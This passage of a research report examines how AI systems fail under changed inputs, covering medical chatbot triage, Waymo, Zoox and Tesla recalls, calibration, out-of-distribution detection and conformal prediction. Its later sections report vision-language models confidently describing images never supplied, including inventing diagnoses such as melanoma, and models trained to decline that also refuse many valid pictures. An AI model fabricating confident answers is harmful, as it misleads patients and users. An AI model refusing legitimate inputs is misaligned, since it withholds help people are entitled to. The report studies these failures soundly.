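The format made little difference to overall accuracy but tripled the error rate for emergencies. For every error in the last row, the judges had classified the reply as "within 24 to 48 hours". In the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. That advice does not fit any of the four levels well.

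An earlier experiment with a different description of an asthma attack found the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to give a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 4 and 25. Neither format was therefore consistently safer across the two experiments.

The experiment did not include ChatGPT Health. A new answer was also generated for each format, so part of the difference could be a real change in the advice and not just in how the judges scored it. The doctor who checked a sample of the replies disagreed with some of the official answers, including the one that sent every patient in the asthma case to the emergency department. The criticism does not explain the missing crisis banner, since the answer format was the same with and without the laboratory results.

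Other tests of chatbots found different errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbots recognised most psychiatric emergencies but tended to overstate the urgency of other cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used questions about breathing problems. In 50 responses to high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in four, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in 11. An error rate measured for one condition or model is therefore a weak guide to the rate for another.

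### The model alone and the model in a person's hands

In all these chatbot tests, the researchers supplied the description of the case. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, tested what happens when ordinary people supply it. They gave 1,298 participants in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what condition might be the cause and what to do next. They randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use, such as a search engine.

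When researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and participants using them did so in less than 44.2%. Participants with a model did no better than the control group on either question.

The gap is about 60 points for naming the condition and about 12 for deciding what to do. Deciding what to do matters more to a patient, and the models were far from reliable at it even on their own.

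The conversations failed at several points. Participants often left out important symptoms, so the model was responding to a different case from the one in the scenario. Models sometimes gave opposite advice to very similar messages. When a model did mention a relevant condition, it often listed several others too, and the participant left the relevant one out of their final answer.

The first two problems concern changed inputs. Not all of those errors are brittleness, because a missing symptom can change the best answer. But giving opposite advice for nearly the same message is brittleness. The last problem is about people, and would remain even if the model's reply were correct. Ramaswamy and colleagues also cite evidence that people under-report symptoms and misapply good advice, and argue that real users would fare worse than their test suggests.

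Fraile Navarro and colleagues are more hopeful about conversation because a chatbot, like a doctor, can ask for missing information. In their experiment, 60% of the written replies gave advice that depended on information the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% asked at least one direct question. They propose tests in which the patient's answers to such questions are written in advance.

Such a test would measure whether a model asks the right questions, but not whether a worried person answers them accurately or follows the advice. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did not predict the failures of real participants. The three models in their trial are now old. Newer ones may be better at drawing out symptoms, but higher scores on complete case descriptions are not evidence that they are. The trial's participants were also acting out a scenario, and people in real pain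 may describe it more or less fully than they did.

### Why archives miss some failures

In practice, collecting more old records may not reveal every failure due to changed inputs, because the records often depend on the workflow that produced them. For example, an archive of gradable eye photographs leaves out those that were too poor to grade because a busy nurse took them in a dim room. Installing a system can also change the inputs, as when nurses retook or edited photographs that the system had rejected.

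Archived data are especially limited for testing conversational systems, because people write their second message in response to the model's first reply, and no archive from before the system's introduction can contain that message. Archives also miss failures due to people and workflow, such as a wasted journey or a correct suggestion that the user ignores. Only a prospective study in which people act on the system's answers can catch both kinds of failure, and it needs to record what happens to patients as well as whether each answer was right.

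A prospective study doesn't by itself show why patients do badly. The cause may be the inputs, the model, the staff or the rule for handling uncertain cases. Researchers can narrow this down by saving every input and running paired tests afterwards. For a chatbot, a doctor could interview a sample of users, add the symptoms they left out, and give the model the completed message. If the advice improves, the model needs to ask more questions, and if the original advice was already right, the problem is how it reached the patient.

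## Driverless cars on public roads

Laboratory tests include only the changes to a scene that researchers choose, but a car on a public road also meets changes that no tester thought of. The fullest public record of driverless travel on public roads comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver.

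A driverless service's crash rate depends on much more than its vision model. Each car carries several kinds of sensor and can ask a human agent for help when a scene is confusing, and the company decides where and in what weather the cars run. A service can therefore have a low crash rate even if its vision model would do badly in conditions the service avoids.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

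According to Waymo, its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The count includes any crash in which a Waymo car made contact and anyone was hurt, in any vehicle or on foot, regardless of fault. Waymo's cars had about 182 such crashes, compared with about 1,023 expected at the human rate over the same mileage. They had three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

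The human rate comes from police crash records and state estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. Waymo's researchers count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crashes are more frequent in dense parts of a city. They also raise the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

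Without that last adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. The 32% is a national estimate and may not fit these cities, but the gap is large even without it. The results for serious injuries (95% fewer) and for crashes that set off an airbag (82% fewer) do not use the adjustment.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Difference (%) |
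|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87 |

Waymo's rate is similar everywhere, while the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The percentage improvement therefore depends heavily on how dangerous local driving is, and would be smaller for the same cars in a city with safer drivers.

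The improvement also differs by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. They had 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 expected. These counts include crashes regardless of fault, so in many of those 88, another driver may have hit the Waymo from behind.

The comparison group is everyone who drives in these places, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That is the right group for estimating how many injuries the service prevents today. It is a lower standard than a sober, attentive driver, but Waymo points out that the crash rate of such drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The age of the cars seems to matter little. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer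 injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

All these crash rates come from surface streets in five areas with hardly any snow. They combine several years of software versions and are not adjusted for the time of day. Waymo does not report a separate result for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for one. It also says the comparison is not meant to settle what level of safety is acceptable.

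### An independent analysis

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Until federal rules changed in 2025, companies had to report even minor bumps that few people would mention to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute's researchers removed duplicates and non-crashes from the 2021 to 2024 reports, then kept only the crashes they judged an ordinary person would have reported. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

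The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. The San Francisco reduction is much smaller than the 90% in Waymo's own table, but it covers an earlier period and includes crashes in which nobody was hurt.

The institute's analysis is independent, but it relies on crash reports that the companies wrote and mileage that Waymo volunteered. Federal rules do not require companies to publish their mileage, and Waymo's competitors don't publish theirs, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for any other robotaxi fleet. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the current data collection system is not good enough for monitoring a large expansion.

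### Flooded roads and construction zones

Recall reports are a second kind of record, and they cover specific failures. A company files one with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, when it finds a safety defect. The company usually sends recalled robotaxis new software or stops them from driving in certain places, rather than bringing them back to a workshop.

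A driverless car can fail in an unusual scene because it does not recognise the scene, or because it recognises it but responds wrongly. The two failures need different fixes. More varied training images might help a car recognise a closed road, but they would do little for a car that already detects the closure and gives it too little weight.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 cars, Waymo describes an empty car that came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit on April 20. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. This was the wrong decision, because the car had enough information to justify stopping. It may also have had a recognition problem, since judging the depth of water is harder than detecting it.

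The same day, Waymo changed its maps and tightened its weather restrictions to keep the cars away from such roads. This was an interim fix, and in a letter about the recall NHTSA told the company to amend its report once it could describe a permanent fix. Floods caused more trouble than the single event in the report suggests. Carscoops' *Waymo's Self-Driving Brain Can't Spot A Closed Freeway* says that Waymo paused service in several cities after its cars repeatedly met flooded roads, and that one car was stranded in Atlanta for close to an hour.

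The June recall concerned freeway construction zones and covered 3,871 cars. Waymo lists 13 events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six happened in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. The report says the cars "did not recognize" the signs.

The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. Cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into the roadworks. Waymo says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The report does not give the number of cars that made each mistake.

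Waymo's repair addressed both problems. New software helped the cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones more weight against other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it tracks planned closures and gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. It began updating the cars on June 16 and returned to the freeways on June 25.

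### Smoke at a fire scene

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its whole fleet in July. According to the recall report, quoted in Barmann (2026), *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*, the software "may fail to detect heavy smoke". On June 20, a Zoox car drove into smoke that hid an active fire scene. No cones marked the area. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. It reversed out after an employee sent it guidance.

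This is the clearest failure of recognition among the 2026 recalls. Braking and steering away were reasonable once the car was inside the scene, but they came too late. Smoke, like fog, is hard to imitate by editing ordinary images, and at a fire it may hide what matters most.

### Closed lanes and police directions

The June repair did not end the freeway problem. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* eight incidents in which Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. The next day, a Waymo car on a California freeway tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

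Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, explains the police manoeuvre known as a traffic break. One or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so nobody can pass while a crew clears debris or a crash from the road ahead. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, but still slowed down and stayed behind the first one.

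The Waymo steered around the patrol cars, so it presumably detected them as vehicles, but it seems not to have recognized that their weaving closed the road to everyone behind them. This error falls between the two kinds of failure, because a system can identify every object in a scene correctly and still misinterpret the situation.

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called their repeated entry into active construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". A week later, Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide.

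Waymo then filed two recalls on the same day, each covering 4,488 cars. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the company said in the recall for closed lanes that a car may, in unusual circumstances, enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. This description does not specify whether the car detected the closure. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events, and at the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix.

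The other recall concerned intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. It covers cars that stop for a hand signal but then move off without a new one. In one case, a Waymo followed an officer's directions, something then briefly hid the officer from view, and the car had a collision. A test on single pictures could not have revealed this fault, because the right action depended on a signal the car had detected earlier. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, before it filed the recall.

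An earlier recall involved a similar mistake. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that cars which had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo sent out new software in late 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after it.

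### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that requires a person in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when necessary. It relies on cameras alone. Tesla began dropping radar in 2021 and introduced software meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Tesla's FSD software properly warns drivers when its view is impaired. The investigation covered an estimated 2.4 million cars, and in March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal, and says the evidence raises concerns about glare, dust and other airborne material. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not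 detect that its view was impaired or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes, and in each, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

In these crashes, the system failed to detect both the other vehicle and its own poor view. The second failure is arguably more dangerous, because safe use depends on the driver stepping in. Tesla judged that a later update to the warning software might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

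The case was still open in July 2026. NHTSA wrote in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle. It asked Tesla how far the system can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and which kinds of poor visibility the system cannot recognise. It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The answers could provide something close to a paired test of the same system in clear and degraded conditions.

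NHTSA also requested monthly mileage for each driving mode. Without it, nine crashes could mean a high risk over a few miles of glare or a low risk over many. Tesla publicly claims that FSD is far safer than human driving. In a letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) called the analysis behind that claim weak and misleading, citing a Reuters investigation. Even a sound comparison would measure the software and the human driver together, so it could not substitute for a driverless record like Waymo's.

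### How a low crash rate and repeated failures fit together

Waymo argues that if its cars could not handle many of the challenging situations that people face, their crash rate would not be so much lower. This is a good argument about situations that come up often, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. It is weak for rare ones, because they hardly affect the average. If s stands for a type of scene,

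overall crash rate = Σₛ (share of miles in s) × (crash rate in s)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a fleet has 0.6 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary driving, and that one mile in 100,000 passes through a scene where the risk is a thousand times higher. The overall rate rises only from 0.600 to 0.606. Over 271.3 million miles, the rare scenes would cause one or two injury crashes and ordinary driving about 163. Chance alone could easily move the number from ordinary driving by a dozen in either direction, so nobody could detect the problem from the total.

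In Waymo's case, the two records barely overlap. The 82% figure excludes freeways, so the freeway incidents could not have affected it, and those in October and November also came after its cut-off date. Driving into a closed lane also does not count as a crash unless the car hits something. The 2026 incidents therefore give no reason to doubt that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets, but the 82% figure is not evidence that the cars were safe around freeway roadworks.

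It is also unclear whether the cars entered closed lanes more often than human drivers do, because none of the recall reports compares the two rates. A confusing row of cones can mislead several people, but the cars in a fleet share software, so a row that misleads one Waymo is likely to mislead the next one that arrives. Of the 13 events in the June report, 12 happened on two days. The usual margins of error for crash rates assume that crashes happen independently, so they would be too narrow for failures that cluster like this.

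The risk is also spread unevenly. A passenger on an ordinary trip across Phoenix benefits from the low average rate, while a road worker behind the cones is exposed mainly to the rare failure. California's regulator based its ban on the danger to construction sites, and a better average elsewhere would not have addressed that concern.

Laboratory results can look much worse than the record on the road partly because researchers test conditions that operators avoid. A researcher who moves a robot's camera measures how the robot performs with the camera in the new position, even if that position is rare in use. An operator like Waymo has a strong reason to keep its cars out of conditions they handle badly, and it did so after the flood, after the construction-zone incidents and again in November. Its crash rate applies to cars driving under those restrictions. If the company lifted them, or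 used the same software in a snowy city, the earlier miles would be much weaker evidence of the cars' safety.

### What recall reports leave out

The number of cars in a recall doesn't measure how often they fail. The June report gives the "estimated percentage with defect" as 100% because all 3,871 cars had the faulty software, but far fewer drove into roadworks. The report also omits how many construction zones the cars handled correctly, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Thirteen failures would be a rate of 1% in 1,300 zones, but 0.01% in 130,000.

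The same gap makes it hard to tell whether the June update helped. It did not solve the problem of closed lanes, since there were eleven incidents in about six weeks. But Waymo may have been driving many more freeway miles by the autumn, and some of the closures may have differed from those in the spring.

Recall reports also depend on what a company notices and chooses to describe. Waymo says it acted on the events it listed "and other events", which it does not describe. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the regulator believes this may have led to under-reporting. A company that monitors its cars closely may therefore file more recalls than a company that has worse cars but monitors them less.

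The evidence for whether a car failed to recognise a scene or recognised it and chose wrongly is mostly a sentence or two in each report. The space for the cause of the defect is blank in the flood and construction-zone reports. To find the cause, engineers could use Waymo's recordings to replay the approach to the May 18 closure in simulation, move the cones or remove the other hazards one at a time, and see which change makes the car stay out. Counting all the closures the cars passed, as well as those they entered, would give a failure rate.

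## Whether a system can tell when it is likely to be wrong

Brittleness does less harm when a system can detect that its answer is probably wrong, because it can then stop, prompt the user for a better picture or pass the case to a person. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's driver-assistance software failed to do this in time. Warnings can come from the model's own confidence, separate programs that check for unfamiliar inputs, or human supervisors.

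### Confidence and calibration

Developers usually treat the highest probability that an image classifier gives to any category as its confidence. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and how often the system is right. To measure it, researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence and compute

calibration error = Σ_b (share of answers in group b) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

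Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers. For 600 of them, its average confidence is 95%, but only 90% are right. For the other 400, its average confidence is 70%, but only 60% are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) measured how calibration error changes when inputs differ from the training data. The study tested ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortions got stronger. The table gives the spread of calibration error across all the distorted versions, in percentage points.

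| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Average of ten networks | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by one number before converting them to probabilities. Developers choose the number that makes confidence match accuracy on ordinary held-out images, so it may not suit distorted ones. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks worked best but took ten times as much computation. In a test on smaller images, five networks gave most of the benefit.

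Broadly trained models can stay well calibrated under natural shifts. *M-PFT* (2026) reports that a vision-language classifier, without further training, had an average calibration error of 3.9 points on four shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches and artworks.

A low calibration error does not guarantee a useful warning. A program that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence does not indicate which answers are wrong. The AUC is a better measure of this. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

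### Stated confidence and internal probabilities

Users can ask a chatbot to state its confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading language models this way on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states a confidence equal to its chance of being right. Two models beat the human tester. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped. Newer models in *ConfidenceBench* were not always better calibrated, although newer agents in the Princeton study were more predictable.

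Small models can be far worse at judging when they are likely to be wrong. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) describes a model with 1.5 billion weights that answered 13.8% of mathematics questions correctly and had a calibration error of 77 points.

In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) questioned GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus about images with noise, blur or heavy compression. The models were overconfident in most of the experiments, and calibration error tended to rise as the damage got worse. GPT-4 Vision declined to answer questions about blurred images much more often than the other two, and was better calibrated on the questions it answered. These models are now old, and the easier image set had only 36 pictures.

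Users of an open model can also measure its confidence by averaging the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared this measure with stated confidence on about 100 food photographs per condition. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. Its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 in most conditions.

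Many of those high AUCs are based on very few errors. The model was 99% accurate on undamaged photographs, so the AUC of 0.92 there depends on a single wrong answer. Strong glare is a fairer test because it produced about 13 wrong answers. With strong glare, the AUC was 0.91 for token probability and 0.69 for stated confidence.

Both signals failed in severe low light. Accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while stated confidence fell by only 2.9 points and token probability by 5.7. The AUC for token probability dropped to 0.62. A second small model showed the same pattern. But in VLM-RobustBench, darkening pictures to a tenth of their brightness hardly affected larger models. Ferdous also added noise to the dark pictures, which may account for part of the difference.

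*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation for why language models' stated confidence is so poorly calibrated. The models' internal values contain a well-calibrated estimate of their accuracy, but the direction that represents it is almost unrelated to the one that represents stated confidence (a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction).

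Methods that read these internal signals can also be brittle. *Confidence Before Answering* found that small add-on programs trained to predict errors did not reliably keep their gains on new subjects. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that its main method cut calibration error from 14 points to 8 when the language changed, but a variant that was well calibrated on familiar questions did worse than raw token probabilities when the type of mathematics changed. *CALIBER* (2026) also reports difficulty with calibration on other subjects after training models to give better confidence estimates on mathematics.

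### How detectors of unfamiliar inputs work

A detector scores each input and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold using only familiar examples, for instance so that 5% of them trigger false alarms. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined the common types of score.

The simplest detector raises an alarm when the classifier's highest probability is low. It fails when an unfamiliar object has the features that separate the known categories. A network trained only on cars and trucks may label a dog "truck" with high confidence, because it never had to learn what distinguishes a dog from either. The detector also raises false alarms on some familiar images that contain several objects, because more than one label is reasonable. Averaged across 14 image models, confidence and similar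 scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images at a 5% false-alarm rate.

Another approach measures distance from the training examples. The detector takes the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer, f(x), and compares it with the average list μ_c for each category c:

distance(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here Σ records how the numbers vary among familiar images, so a difference counts for less if such differences are common. The method works only if the network computes different numbers for unfamiliar objects than for familiar ones. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, its numbers for dogs overlapped with those for cats. The detector's AUC for dogs was 0.54, barely better than chance.

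A detector can also compare several models and raise an alarm when they disagree. Li and colleagues argue that this signal weakens with more familiar training data, because the data leaves less room for the models to differ. In their small experiment, detection got worse as the training set grew.

Networks disagree more often on unfamiliar photographs, but they also share many mistakes. Two of the ImageNet networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained gave the same answer for 49% of ObjectNet photographs, although each was right on only about 26%. They must therefore have given the same wrong answer on at least 23% of the photographs, and comparing their answers would not have revealed those errors.

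Most of these tests used new kinds of object, while brittleness mainly concerns familiar objects in new conditions. Developers try to keep a network's output the same when the lighting or camera changes, but this removes the signal a detector needs to notice the change. Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain about a large set of outside images. It became better at detecting most new kinds of object, but its accuracy on familiar objects in changed conditions fell by more than ten points.

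### What abstention costs

Suppose a system receives 10,000 images, of which 200 are unfamiliar. A detector that catches 90% of the unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones raises 180 correct alarms and 490 false ones, so only 27% of its alarms are right. It also misses 20 unfamiliar images. A detector with the average performance that Li and colleagues measured would catch fewer than 80 of the 200 with the same number of false alarms.

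Abstention means declining to answer and passing the case to a person or a safer procedure. It trades coverage, the share of inputs the system answers, for accuracy on those it answers. If the system is right on 95% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones, it makes 590 errors in 10,000 answers without a detector. If false alarms fall on familiar images at random, abstaining on all 670 alarms reduces coverage to 93.3% and errors to about 475, so accuracy rises only from 94.1% to 94.9%.

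Nearly all the remaining errors are on familiar images, which this kind of detector cannot flag. A confidence threshold might catch some of them. Either way, someone has to handle the 670 cases. The Thai eye clinics had a similar problem when their system rejected photographs.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Instead of abstaining, a classifier can return a set of possible labels, and a person can treat a long list as a sign of doubt. Conformal prediction builds such sets with a guarantee that the right label will be included at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the usual procedure, here for a rate of 90%:

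1. Collect 500 labelled images that the classifier did not train on.
2. Score each image as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right label.
3. Sort the scores and take the 451st smallest, since 501 × 0.9 rounds up to 451.
4. For a new image, include every label whose score would be no higher than that.

If the 451st score is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 15%.

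The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new image comes from the same source as the 500, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 501 places in the combined order. The chance that it falls in the first 451 is 451/501, or just over 90%. The guarantee holds however bad the classifier is, although a bad one will produce long, unhelpful sets.

The first step of the argument fails under distribution shift. If the new images are darker than the 500 images and the classifier gives their correct labels lower probabilities, their scores will tend to fall near the end of the order, and fewer than 90% of the sets will contain the correct label.

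Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, measured the loss for CLIP and two similar models. They set the threshold on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested it on drawings of the same kinds of objects. With the simple score above, the sets contained the right label for 77% to 84% of drawings. With a score that adds up the probabilities of all labels ranked at or above the right one, the figure was about 86%.

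The 86% is an average over 1,000 kinds of object. For 10% to 12% of them, the sets contained the right label less than 70% of the time, and for the worst kinds they never did. When the target was raised to 99.9%, the sets for CLIP's worst kind still contained the right label only 31% of the time, and CLIP's sets included an average of 453 of the 1,000 labels.

An operator could not have identified the weak categories beforehand, because a category's accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly predicted how well the sets would cover it in drawings. Using photographs to set a separate threshold for each category did not help with drawings. Thresholds set on labelled drawings raised coverage of the worst category to about 75%, but they required labelled drawings of every category.

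A shift is easier to handle when only the mix of known groups changes. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) created 100 test environments by varying the mix of 26 groups of images. The standard method missed its 95% target in a significant number of them, while an adaptive version met it in most. The adaptive version could help a clinic when its mix of patients changes, but not when it buys an unfamiliar scanner.

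### Vision-language models without a usable image

Leading models often fail to notice that an image is missing, which should be the easiest fault to detect. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions common in benchmark tests, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

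The invented details could be dangerous. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any image. Its most common diagnoses included melanoma and a severe type of heart attack. A patient whose skin photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a diagnosis of melanoma.

Benchmark accuracy can hide this fault. Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six visual benchmarks when given no images, because the questions contained many clues to the answers.

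In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models whether an object was in a picture and gave them an explicit "unknown" option. With no picture, six of the seven never chose it, although accuracy was close to chance. When heavy noise covered the picture, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time. Gemma 3 did so 78% of the time, though it never had when the picture was absent. None of the other five chose it more than 16% of the time. With three-quarters of the picture blacked out, no model chose "unknown" more than 9% of the time. This is less clearly a fault, since the remaining quarter often showed enough for a correct answer.

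Blurring only the detail that a question asks about is a more precise test. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) blurred labels in scientific charts so that nobody could work them out from the rest of the figure. When asked directly about these labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged the problem in 71% of cases and GPT-5.2 in only 8%. None of the other six models exceeded 19%. GPT-5.2 read one blurred label, "Academic Funding", as "Customer Support", a category that was not in the chart.

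The same two models resisted false captions equally well. When a caption contradicted the chart, their descriptions followed the chart for 89% of the false claims, compared with 5% for Phi-4 Multimodal. The two models also described undamaged charts about equally well. A buyer who tested only descriptions and captions would have had no reason to expect the models to behave so differently when labels were unreadable.

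### Training a model to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. A model that ignores the picture does worse on the training objective only by the amount of information the picture adds once the question is known, which can be very little. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so nothing teaches the model to decline to answer.

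Their remedy paired each training question with the right picture, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind (such as another patient's chest X-ray) and a wrong one of a different kind. The model learned to answer only when shown the right picture. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in an experiment that varied the training examples. The middle three columns give the share of unsuitable pictures for which the model answered as if they were valid.

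| Training examples | Blank (%) | Wrong, same kind (%) | Wrong, different kind (%) | Right pictures refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Right and blank | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| Right and both wrong kinds | 21.8 | 15.0 | 1.6 | 26.4 |
| All four | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |

Training on blank pictures alone made the model much worse at handling wrong pictures. Declining to answer carried over to subjects absent from the training data, such as a new type of medical image, but the model needed examples of each kind of fault.

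Ahmed and colleagues' full method also made models refuse some valid pictures. Across four training runs of the same model that differed only in random seed, the share refused ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%, and in one run with another model it reached 44.3%. After training, developers can adjust the balance between refusing valid pictures and answering unsuitable ones by changing the threshold for declining. In one case, a small change cut refusals of valid pictures from 29.2% to 10.0%, while the model still answered about 10% of unsuitable pictures. A hospital would need to check both error rates for the exact version it installs.

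### People as the last safeguard

When a system gives no warning of an error, safety depends on a person noticing it. People are poor at noticing rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known experiment in which people searched pictures for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

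Training and experience do not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport screeners, and reports that drivers notice fewer road hazards when hazards are rare. Cancer screening and baggage checks are harder still because well under 1% of cases contain a target (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*).

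Simple remedies for missing rare targets have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven, including making people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Only short bursts of trials with many targets, followed by feedback on whether people had been right, increased detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases with known cancers did not catch more cancers than having two people read each image.

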